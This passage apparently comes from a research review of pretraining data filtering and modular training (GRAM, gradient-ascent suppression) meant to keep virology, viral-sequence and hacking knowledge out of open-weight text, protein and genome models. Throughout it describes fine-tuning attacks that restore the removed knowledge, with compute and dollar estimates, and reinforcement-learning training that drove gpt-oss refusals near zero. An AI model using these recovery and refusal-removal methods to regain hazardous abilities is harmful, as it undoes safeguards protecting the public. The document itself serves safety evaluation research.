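Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once, in a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). They add a small module for each subject to every layer of the network. The output of the layer is

h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in),

where E₁ is the large core module, the other Eᵢ are the small ones, and mᵢ is 1 if module i is switched on and 0 if it is off. Text on virology always updates the virology module and updates the core only some of the time. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of what the model learned from that text.

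The main experiment used models of 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a private codebase. The comparison covered five versions, one with none of these four subjects and four with one subject each. GRAM produced all five from a single training run, while filtering needed five runs, and the resulting models performed about equally well. GRAM's four modules can also be combined, which gives 16 possible versions.

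A simpler method did equally well in this experiment. Roland and colleagues trained a model on filtered text, froze it, and then trained a separate LoRA adapter on each special subject. A developer who already has a filtered model can therefore publish it and keep a private virology adapter for trusted users, without using GRAM. However, the adapters worked badly when several were switched on together, while GRAM's modules did not interfere with one another.

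GRAM had a larger advantage over filtering when half of the training text had no labels. Roland and colleagues measured a model's knowledge by how far through training an ordinary model was when it reached the same loss. With half the labels missing, the filtered model was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, and the GRAM model was as good as one 60% of the way through. The 60% is on a very different scale from Rathi and Radford's 1/7000, because Roland and colleagues compared points within one training run, where a model gets most of its improvement early, while Rathi and Radford compared models of different sizes.

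GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, although the two largest sizes had only one run each. The fine-tuning attack used only about 500,000 tokens per subject, roughly an eightieth of the virology text in the main experiment. Nobody has yet tested whether the separation survives instruction training. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues call the work preliminary and note that Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not applied the method to its production models.

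For an open release, the developer would remove the hazardous modules and publish the rest of the model. Unlike a developer who only filters, and so never creates such modules, they would then have to keep the removed modules secret, because anyone who obtained the virology module could add it back. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module has 49.2 million parameters and would fit in a file of about 100 megabytes.

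The full and reduced models are also a poorer scientific comparison than two matched models trained separately. In the main GRAM experiment, half of the batches on special subjects also updated the core, so the reduced model had some direct training on virology. A researcher who wants to study a network that has never learned a subject still needs a filtered model.

### Training against the removed text

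Filtering leaves the removed documents unused. *DETER* tests whether they can make the model harder to retrain. The researchers, at the Swiss university EPFL, removed the most medical fifth of FineWeb-Edu, measured in tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on the most medical of the removed documents in the opposite direction, called gradient ascent. An ordinary step lowers the loss and so makes the text more probable:

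θ ← θ − η∇L(ordinary text).

A suppression step makes the medical text less probable:

θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text),

where η is the learning rate and c, usually 3 or 5, sets the strength of the suppression. (These formulas leave out the running averages that a real optimiser keeps.) One extra step in 50 adds about 2% to the computation. The method also needs between a third and a half more memory, because the two kinds of step must keep separate running averages. When they shared them in a model of 113 million parameters, the loss on biology text rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57.

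The table gives results for the largest model, which had just over 1 billion parameters. The first three columns of figures show the change in loss compared with an unfiltered model. The last column shows how many tokens of PubMed text it took to bring the model's loss on PubMed text back to the unfiltered model's level.

| Method | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions | Tokens to recover |
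|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Suppression made recovery take 3 times as many tokens as document filtering alone at 113 million parameters, and this advantage grew with model size to 20 times. It did little harm to performance on general text. But loss on biology questions rose by a third more than under filtering alone, and loss on general exam questions rose by 0.16 instead of 0.03. Suppression would therefore make a biology assistant somewhat worse, though less so than token filtering at the strength tested here.

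Recovery takes very little compute in absolute terms. By the usual 6PD formula, fine-tuning a model of this size on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about 40 seconds at the processor speed estimated earlier for the *Deep Ignorance* attack. Recovery after document filtering alone would take about 2 seconds.

A model is unlikely to learn medicine in 2 seconds, so the test probably measures something easier. The unfiltered model had trained on web pages, with no extra training on PubMed papers. A filtered model trained on a few dozen of these papers quickly learns how journal articles are written, which lowers its loss even if it learns hardly any medicine. This shortcut wasn't available in the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, because the model had trained on Wikipedia from the start. Recovery after document filtering took 85 million tokens in that experiment.

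The medical questions are a better guide to what the model knows. *DETER* continued the attack until it had used about 16 million tokens, or 0.08% of the pretraining total. By then, the suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered one, but no worse than the token-filtered one. So suppression slows an attacker down at first but may have no lasting advantage over careful token filtering. The researchers suggest combining the two but have not tried it.

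### What medicine can stand in for

Medicine is a convenient substitute for hazardous knowledge in experiments. Like dangerous virology, it depends on many specific facts, and small models learn enough of it to measure. It is also closely related to biology, which the method should leave intact. Experiments on medicine can therefore show which of several methods removes a subject most cleanly, and whether the ranking changes with model size.

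Experiments on removing medical knowledge are less informative about how well a method would work on a real hazard, because medicine is so common. *DETER* could remove a fifth of its corpus and still have plenty of strongly medical text for the suppression steps. In the *Deep Ignorance* corpus, probably only about 1% of the web pages contained even proxy knowledge of biological threats. With so little text, a classifier has fewer examples to learn from, and a larger share of its detections are false alarms. False alarms do more harm in suppression than in filtering, because they make the model actively worse at harmless subjects. But a rare subject is also less likely to come up in passing in ordinary documents, which might make it easier to remove.

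Loss on medical text is also a poor measure of the worst case, because a model can be bad at predicting medical papers in general and still reproduce the few facts that matter for a particular weapon.

### Why teaching false facts failed

In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, training on false biology papers gave almost no extra protection. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the papers mostly made the models more familiar with biological language.

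The comparison with gradient ascent supports this explanation. A false paper is still mostly normal biology text, so ordinary training on it makes such text more probable, whereas gradient ascent makes it less probable. *DETER* also compared gradient ascent with six other ways to suppress medical text in a small model. Some of these trained the model to predict something else, such as a weaker model's guesses or a uniform distribution over all tokens. Gradient ascent gave the best balance between resistance and general ability. None of the alternatives taught false facts, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that a developer gains little by replacing the missing knowledge.

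### What a team would publish

The methods differ in what a team could hand to other developers, and in whether it would still need a filtered corpus.

| Method | Most useful thing to publish | Is a filtered corpus still needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Token filtering | The token classifier, or labels for a public corpus | Yes, though labels on the original text can replace a separate copy |
| Gradient masking and GRAM | Training code, and weights with the hazardous part deleted | No, but the hazardous text needs labels |
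| Suppression | Training code and weights | Not strictly, but it works better with one |
| False facts | Weights, as a negative result | Yes, in the version tested |

Token filtering is the easiest method to share, because its classifier works with any training program. Token labels for a public corpus would be even simpler to use. For a real hazard, though, publishing them would be more dangerous than publishing a list of removed documents, because the labels would mark the exact sentences that contain hazardous knowledge.

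Gradient masking, GRAM and suppression change the training program, so another developer has to adopt the code and tune it for a different model. Roland and colleagues expect that using GRAM in production would take significant effort and add complexity that leading developers may not want. The code for all three methods is public, but outsiders also need the hazardous text to rerun an experiment, and a team working on a real hazard would have to withhold it.

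Suppression made medical knowledge harder to restore in a 113-million-parameter model even when the medical text stayed in the corpus, but combining it with document filtering gave a much better balance between resisting restoration and keeping general ability. *DETER* predicts that filtering will matter more in larger models, which may have enough capacity to learn medicine from the ordinary training steps despite the suppression.

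All of these methods require someone to identify the hazardous text first, though GRAM and gradient masking tolerate more mistakes. Developers could therefore use a well-tested classifier with any of them, but a filtered corpus is of little use for GRAM or gradient masking, which need the hazardous text left in.

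## Filtering viral sequences from protein and genome models

The most common type of protein language model is trained to predict hidden amino acids (the building blocks of proteins), about 15% of each sequence, from the rest. Genome models work on DNA. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute built with NVIDIA, predicts the next letter (A, C, G or T) in a DNA sequence and was trained on 9 trillion letters, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Organisms with badly broken proteins tend to die out, so a model that predicts natural sequences well has learned something about which changes a protein can tolerate. Biologists use these models to assess mutations, predict structures and design proteins, and some of these uses could help someone redesign a virus.

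Leaving viruses out of the training data became the usual safeguard, probably because the alternatives are poor and the filtering is easy. Developers usually publish the weights, and most of these models take sequences rather than written requests, so there is little they could be trained to refuse. Public databases label each sequence with the organism it came from, and developers can use that label to remove viruses. Filtering also removes little of the data. In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) counted 119 groups of similar proteins from cellular organisms for every viral group in UniRef50, a standard training database.

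Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people) but kept bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. ScienceBlog reports that in the developers' tests, Evo 2 did no better than chance on some tasks with the excluded viruses and produced "effectively random" sequences when prompted to write the viruses' proteins. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model with 1.4 billion parameters, removed viral proteins and some proteins from organisms on a US list of dangerous agents and toxins. According to *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, they also filtered harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

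Not every developer filters out viral sequences. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes two models trained on sequences from viruses, including human pathogens. Their developers consider the risk low because the models analyse sequences and do not generate whole new ones. The original ESM-2, a widely used protein model, was also trained on viral sequences, and anyone can download it.

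### The ESM-2 filtering experiment

The fullest test of this safeguard is *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, an October 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute and partners. The researchers trained ESM-2 models from scratch on data with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained each model for 150,000 steps, or about 315 billion tokens (one token is one amino acid).

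They used four filters, each of which removes everything the one above it removes and more.

| Filter | Sequences removed | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect people | 55,929 | 0.113% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.264% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.878% |
| All viruses and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

More than four-fifths of the proteins the widest filter removes are not viral. The researchers removed them because a model might learn about a viral protein from related proteins in bacteria or animals. At 3 billion parameters, they had the resources to train only models with the two widest filters and an otherwise identical unfiltered model. They trained 23 models in total, each once.

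They tested the models on three tasks. In sequence modelling, they hid one amino acid at a time and measured how much probability the model gave to the right one:

loss(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | the rest of the sequence),

where n is the number of amino acids they tested in sequence x. The test used 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral sequences that no model had trained on. The loss is in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give.

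The second task was to predict the effects of mutations. For a change from amino acid a to amino acid b at position i, the model's score is

score = log p(xᵢ = b | the rest) − log p(xᵢ = a | the rest).

A very negative score means that the mutation is unlikely under the model and so probably harms the protein. The researchers compared the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. They used 217 sets of measurements, called assays, including 31 on viral proteins.

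The third task, contact prediction, was to identify amino acids that are far apart along a protein chain but touch when it folds. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on one position when it processes another. The classifier had to identify touching pairs at least 24 positions apart in 1,403 viral chains and 1,403 comparable non-viral ones.

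### Larger models lose more

The table compares models trained without any viruses to unfiltered models of the same size, on viral proteins only.

| Parameters | Rise in loss (nats) | Change in mutation correlation | Change in contact precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | no material fall |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | no material fall |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.58 points |
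| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.70 points |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.80 points |

The caption to the researchers' table of these figures mistakenly describes a rise in loss as an improvement. A rise in loss of 0.173 nats means the filtered model assigns the correct amino acid about 16% less probability, as a geometric mean. The fall in mutation correlation is statistically significant only at the two largest model sizes, so a trial with a 35-million-parameter model would not have detected it.

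Filtering hardly changed performance on non-viral proteins. The loss stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's at every size, and contact prediction improved by 0.6 percentage points at 3 billion parameters.

The gap widens because the unfiltered models gain more from extra size. From the smallest model to the largest, viral mutation correlation rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and 0.071 for the filtered ones. Rathi and Radford saw the same widening when they filtered medical content from text. Longer training would probably widen the gap further. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter's effect on viral loss grew from 0.058 nats after 25,000 steps to 0.147 after 150,000, measured on a larger set of validation sequences. Meta trained its original ESM-2 models for 500,000 steps.

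Removing the non-viral relatives made no difference at 8 million parameters. At 3 billion, it raised viral loss by 0.086 nats, on top of the 0.173 from removing the viruses themselves, so the largest models had evidently learned a fair amount about viruses from non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, removing only the human-infecting families still had much of the effect of the widest filter. It raised viral loss by 0.102 nats, compared with 0.161 for the widest filter, which removed 42 times as many sequences.

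### What the average conceals

The researchers also divided the viral test sequences into five groups. These are the results at 650 million parameters, again for the filter that removes all viruses.

| Group | Test sequences | Rise in loss (nats) | Share of the total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteriophages and unclassified viruses | 1,462 | 0.029 | 6.5% |
| Other viruses of eukaryotes | 1,472 | 0.027 | 6.2% |
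| Other human-infecting viruses | 1,461 | 0.361 | 81.6% |
| Pathogens on official control lists | 493 | 0.070 | 5.3% |
| Influenza A | 273 | 0.008 | 0.3% |

Most of the rise in loss is on human-infecting viruses that are not on the control lists, and most of that comes from one family, Retroviridae, which includes HIV. At 3 billion parameters, this family accounts for about 77.5% of the total rise but only 926 of the 5,161 test sequences. Loss rose by roughly 0.75 nats on retroviral proteins and by about 0.05 on the rest, so the average rise of 0.173 represents neither group well. The average also depends on the make-up of the test set, where retroviruses are 18% of the viral sequences, compared with 3% of the viral sequences that the filter removed.

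The mutation results have the same pattern. The correlation fell by 0.342 on the six retroviral assays and by 0.018 on the nine from Orthomyxoviridae, the influenza family. Without the retroviral assays, the average fall at 3 billion parameters would be 0.072 instead of 0.124.

Filtering can remove only what a model would otherwise have learned, and the unfiltered models had learned far more about retroviruses than about influenza. Across viral families, filtering tended to reduce performance more where the unfiltered model had done better. Bigot and colleagues found a similar difference between retroviruses and influenza in ESMC, a newer family of protein models whose training data included viral sequences. As the models grew from 300 million to 6 billion parameters, they predicted many more retroviral proteins well, but influenza proteins remained hard to predict. Bigot and colleagues suggest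 that retroviral proteins are easier because many have counterparts in ordinary cells. Reverse transcriptase, for example, also occurs in mobile stretches of animal and plant DNA.

The average fall of 0.124 is little evidence that filtering makes a model useless for redesigning influenza, because the fall comes almost entirely from other viruses. The filtered model is poor at influenza, but so is the unfiltered one, so these results barely test the filter on that virus. ESM-2 is weak on viruses compared with other protein models. A stronger model might learn influenza well from the same data, and these results don't show how much of that learning a filter would prevent.

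A developer concerned about particular pathogens should therefore name them in advance, report the filtered and unfiltered scores for each, and judge the filter by the worst case. Estimating the effect for each pathogen takes more measurements than estimating an average. On Flaviviridae, the family that includes dengue and Zika, the correlation fell by 0.294, but with only three assays, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.614 to a rise of 0.025.

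WMDP-Bio has the same weakness because it combines results on six topics into a single percentage. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could have lost nearly all their knowledge of one topic and much less of another, and the overall score would not show the difference.

### What it costs to restore the lost ability

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the removed viral sequences, and counted an ability as recovered once the model matched its counterpart trained on unfiltered data. The table gives the computation needed for recovery after the widest filter, in exaFLOP (10¹⁸ operations). The loss figures are for bacteriophages and unclassified viruses.

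| Parameters | Loss | Mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The most expensive case requires 14 to 24 exaFLOP, less than half a percent of the computation used to train the model. That would take 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor and cost $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models cost a similar amount, $50, although it is unclear whether it restored all the filtered knowledge.

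Even $79 may overstate the cost of recovering hazardous knowledge, because it is for the group that took longest to recover, which is mostly harmless to people. At 650 million parameters, recovering the listed pathogens took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOP, or about $4 to $6.

The recovery seems to be real and not an artifact of the loss. When the researchers trained the recovered 3-billion-parameter model further on laboratory measurements of viral and non-viral mutations, its correlation on new viral assays came within 0.001 of its unfiltered twin's. A few assays still lagged after the full 5,000 steps, but no model scored more than 0.05 below its twin on more than two of the 45 viral assays, and the largest shortfall was 0.136.

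At 650 million parameters, recovery training raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, more than filtering itself had. That increase is small compared with the gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats that the training closed on viral proteins, so it would matter little to someone interested only in viruses.

### Whether larger models are harder to restore

The researchers report that the share of pretraining tokens needed to recover the loss grows with model size, contrary to Rathi and Radford's finding on text. Larger models learned more from each step, but their loss also had further to fall.

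The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Rathi and Radford pretrained larger models on more text, so fine-tuning tokens could fall as a share of pretraining tokens even if their number rose. In the ESM-2 experiment, every model was pretrained on the same 315 billion tokens, so the share could rise only if the number of fine-tuning tokens did.

The rise is also less certain at the top of the range. Each token takes 4.1 times as much computation in the 3-billion-parameter model as in the 650-million-parameter one. Dividing the larger model's 14 to 24 exaFLOP by 4.1 gives 3.4 to 5.9, which overlaps with the smaller model's 4.1 to 4.6, so the larger model may have needed no more tokens. It needed more computation mainly because each token took more, and for that reason recovery would require more computation in larger models whichever study is right about the share.

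The researchers think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. From $79, it has a long way to go.

### Tests on Evo 2 without an unfiltered twin

Two earlier studies attacked Evo 2 itself, using the 7-billion-parameter version. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) used four H100 processors to fine-tune it on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people, then tested it on 12 others. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy on bacteriophages.

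Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a model that guesses evenly among DNA's four letters has a perplexity of 4. On the 12 unseen viruses, median perplexity was 3.83 for the original Evo 2, 3.73 for the copy trained on bacteriophages and 3.55 for the copy trained on human viruses. The difference between the two copies was not statistically significant. The copy trained on human viruses reached 2.16 on the viruses it had trained on, so it had mostly learned those particular genomes.

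Black and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify mutations that help a virus they had not seen escape antibodies. The attacked model scored 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.8 for a purpose-built tool. They conclude that data exclusion is unlikely to be fully robust. The evidence supports a modest version of that claim, because the gain on unseen viruses was small.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, built BioRiskEval, a broader set of tests that covers sequence modelling on viruses that infect people, mutation effects in 16 sets of laboratory measurements, and the virulence of 369 influenza strains, meaning how deadly they are to mice.

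Less than one H100-hour of fine-tuning on related species lowered Evo 2's perplexity on an unseen species to its level on harmless plasmids (small loops of DNA), which were in its training data. When Wei and colleagues held out a whole genus (a group of related species), however, perplexity fell by only about 20% in one family and did not fall significantly in another, even with much longer training. In a separate test, 28.9 H100-hours of fine-tuning raised the correlation between the model's predictions and mutation effects from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of ESM-2.

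Wei and colleagues also tried linear probing, which fits a simple formula to the model's internal activations without changing the model. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.159 with mutation effects and 0.46 with virulence. They take this as a sign that Evo 2 acquired harmful knowledge despite the filter. Their comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, a text model not trained on DNA sequences, makes that less clear. Evo 2's probe beat Llama's by 52.8% on mutation effects, so Llama's correlation was about 0.10, two-thirds of Evo 2's. Some of the probe's performance must therefore have come from the labelled viral examples used to fit it. Wei and colleagues call the correlations modest and not readily exploitable.

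### Why the twin matters

Neither study could say how much of the lost ability came back, because nobody has published an Evo 2 trained with the viruses left in. If F is the filtered model's score, A its score after the attack and U the score of an unfiltered twin, then

share recovered = (A − F) / (U − F).

For mutation effects, the filtered Evo 2 scored 0.034 before Wei and colleagues' attack and 0.164 after it. The attack restored 96% of what the filter removed if an unfiltered Evo 2 would have scored 0.17, but 36% if it would have scored 0.40. Their measurements are compatible with both possibilities.

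ESM-2's performance on viruses does not show how Evo 2 would have performed without its data filter, because ESM-2 was trained on proteins instead of DNA, has a different architecture and needs a different scoring formula. Comparing Evo 2's perplexity on viruses with its perplexity on plasmids does not isolate the filter's effect either, since some kinds of DNA are more predictable than others. Black and colleagues' bacteriophage control helps separate the effect of training on human viruses from the effect of fine-tuning in general, but it cannot show what ability the original filter removed.

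The lack of an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison also weakens the claim that the filter worked. Evo 2 performs poorly on the viruses its developers excluded, but protein models trained on influenza also perform poorly on it, so the filter may not be the cause.

They have not released their models, data or fine-tuning code because they consider the combination hazardous. Outsiders who want to compare a filtered model with its unfiltered counterpart therefore still have to use models trained on text, such as EleutherAI's.

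### What carries over to text models

As with protein and genome models, testing a filter for a text model requires comparing it with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data and reporting results separately for each hazard. A trial on very small models can also miss an effect that appears in larger ones. Attacks on text models take little compute, about as much as attacks on protein models.

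The ESM-2 results provide much less evidence about whether someone attacking a text model could find suitable data, because viral sequences are already sorted by species in public databases, whereas text documents have to be found and selected. The researchers are more hopeful about new biological data, because their models did not readily generalise from one viral family to another. Wei and colleagues likewise saw little transfer between genera. Controlling access to new sequences from a dangerous family might therefore protect against models trained later. Text about that family is harder to control, because the same finding can appear in a paper, a lecture and a news report.

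Filtering is also more precise for proteins than for text. The ESM-2 researchers looked up each protein's source organism and corrected a few entries by hand, whereas a text filter has to predict what each page contains and makes many mistakes. Training on viral proteins did almost nothing to improve the models' performance on other proteins, so removing them did little harm. A text filter for dangerous virology is more likely to reduce a model's knowledge of related subjects such as vaccine research and ordinary medicine.

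ESM-2 also cannot read a paper that a user supplies, something a filtered text model does quite well. Some newer protein models look up related sequences while they run, and the researchers warn that filtering may be less effective for these models.

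## Filtered models from commercial developers and changes in training data

At least two companies have filtered hazardous material from the training data of large open-weight language models and published some measure of the effect. OpenAI cut biology material from the training data for gpt-oss in 2025 and found that this made almost no difference. The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed hacking material from the data for Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026 and reported a modest drop in the model's score on one internal test. Both companies kept their filters and training data private, so outsiders can check much less of this work than of *Deep Ignorance*.

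### What OpenAI filtered from gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier closed model, to remove text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half. Their brief description does not cover how the filters work or how much text they removed.

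To test whether the cut mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose training data had not been cut in the same way. The two models did about equally well on general science and mathematics tests, so the researchers expected o4-mini to do better on biology. They first trained o4-mini, like gpt-oss, to stop refusing requests, so that refusals would not distort the comparison. The two models still had similar biology scores, and the researchers concluded that the cut had no substantial effect.

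Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, later wrote that OpenAI's negative results were hard to reconcile with his own and Anthropic's. He did not name a paper, but he probably meant this comparison.

The comparison is fairly good evidence that halving a model's biology data achieves little, but much weaker evidence against filtering. If a fact appears in five documents and a developer discards half of all documents at random, the chance of removing all five is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. A filter that catches 98% of such documents has a 0.98⁵, or about 90%, chance of removing all five. If OpenAI made its cut by repeating the biology datasets less often, every fact in them stayed in the training data.

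The comparison may not have tested the GPT-4o filters, because the text used for o4-mini may have gone through them too. The only difference in data that Wallace and colleagues mention is the cut in biology datasets. The gpt-oss and o4-mini models may also differ in size, architecture and later training, any of which could hide an effect of the pretraining data. The tests were also different from WMDP-Bio. Several required the models to find mistakes in laboratory protocols or explain failed experiments, which depends less on individual facts.

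Wallace and colleagues suggest that the result may also be reassuring, because an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. This is plausible for ordinary biology, which the model's training data already covered well, but less so for the documents that the weapons filters removed, which may contain facts found nowhere else in that data.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study

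Wallace and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become if a skilled attacker fine-tuned it. They assumed the attacker had machine learning expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but not the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

OpenAI researchers attacked the larger of the two gpt-oss models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards successful attempts. Rewarding answers to unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero without harming general ability. For biology, the researchers then trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including the WMDP biology and chemistry sets. They also used o3, a closed OpenAI model, to insert errors into laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, they trained gpt-oss on hacking puzzles in a simulated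 computer terminal.

The attacked model scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at debugging protocols. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level for biology, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

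This attack was more demanding than the one on the *Deep Ignorance* models, but it cannot show whether the filter helped, because Wallace and colleagues did not put an unfiltered gpt-oss through the same training and the browser could supply information that the weights lacked. The study is more useful for deciding whether to release the model, since it estimates what an attacker could get from the model regardless of why its abilities are limited.

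OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models it was compared with. OpenAI acknowledges that this underestimates what an attacker could do with the other models, so the comparison makes gpt-oss look somewhat more dangerous relative to them than it should.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. It met that deadline, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model has about 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 104 billion for each token. The licence allows anyone to modify and fine-tune it, with extra conditions for large businesses. Few people can run it at home, because the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed.

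The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot found hacking material in its mid-training text and its reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workspaces that set tasks and check the results. Some of these tasks involved looking for vulnerabilities in software. Moonshot removed the hacking text and tasks but kept its general coding material.

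The company then tested internally how well models find and exploit software vulnerabilities. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The Indian Express, which carried a Reuters report on the launch, adds that K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3, and that nobody had independently verified the results.

The filtering seems to have started late in training. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model shares its base with K3 and differs mainly in its later training. The model therefore probably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking from ordinary web pages. Rathi and Radford's experiments suggest that filtering this late is much less effective. The *Deep Ignorance* models don't show how well late filtering works, because none of them combined unfiltered pretraining with filtered annealing.

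### How much the 9.5-point drop shows

The published scores suggest that Moonshot's test is very small. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report, reprints the results for K3.1 Pro and two rival models. Each score, including the one for the unrestricted version, matches a whole number of problems out of 21.

| Model | Score | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
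| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the measures | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |

A test of 42 problems would also fit the scores, but only if all four models happened to solve an even number. If there were 21 problems and each model attempted each one once, the filtered version of K3.1 Pro solved only two fewer than the unrestricted version. If the two versions were equally capable and disagreed on only two problems, chance alone would favour the unrestricted version on both a quarter of the time. The drop is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence that the measures worked.

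Even taken at face value, the drop would not hinder an attacker much. The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved 81% of the problems, and an attacker can usually try again.

Differences between developers' models can be much larger than this. GLM-5.3 scored 24 points below K3.1 Pro, and on ExploitBench, another hacking test, it scored 54.4% to K3.1 Pro's 74.7%. Moonshot was therefore right to compare K3.1 Pro with a version of itself.

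### Judging a release by what others have released

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro seems to meet that standard. On ExploitBench, three closed models scored between 83% and 100%. On ExploitGym, a harder test, the same three scored between 30.4% and 42.4%, while K3.1 Pro scored 20.7%. These are Moonshot's own figures, and they do not show whether the unrestricted version would have failed to meet the standard.

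The standard is lenient because an attacker may get more practical help from a slightly weaker model that anyone can alter than from a closed model with its safeguards on. When the British and American governments tested K3, for example, they switched off the safeguards of the closed models used for comparison, which the public cannot do.

A standard tied to the frontier also becomes easier to meet whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. A developer could always stay behind the frontier and still release, within a year, a model with abilities that would fail the test today. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing open-weight models has the same weakness.

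Moonshot also had a reason to advertise a reduction. The week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that help find vulnerabilities.

### What outsiders can test

The British and American institutes tested K3 together. NIST, the American standards institute, reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* gives K3's ExploitBench score as 32%. Moonshot reports 74.7% for K3.1 Pro, but the testers may have used different settings, so the difference does not measure how much the newer model improved.

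The security company Irregular also tested K3. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) attributes the remaining gap between K3 and closed models more to unreliability on long tasks than to a lack of basic security knowledge. If that is right, removing hacking text from the training data will do little to limit a model's hacking ability, because practice on ordinary coding tasks can make the model more reliable.

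K3.1 Pro fits this explanation. In a public ranking based on real users' sessions, its reliability score for typed computer commands rose from 4.5% below the average model to 7.9% above it. It also beat K3 on Moonshot's hacking test, even though Moonshot had removed hacking tasks from its training. General training may well have added more hacking ability than the filtering took away, though other changes could have contributed.

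Anyone with enough hardware can now fine-tune K3.1 Pro on hacking material. By the usual 6PD formula, an attack with 305 million tokens, as in *Deep Ignorance*, would take

6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

That is about 15 times the computation for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, or around $750 at the same price and efficiency. The real cost would be higher because the model has to be spread over many processors. Reinforcement learning on hacking tasks would cost even more but would be a more realistic attack, since hacking depends on practice as well as knowledge.

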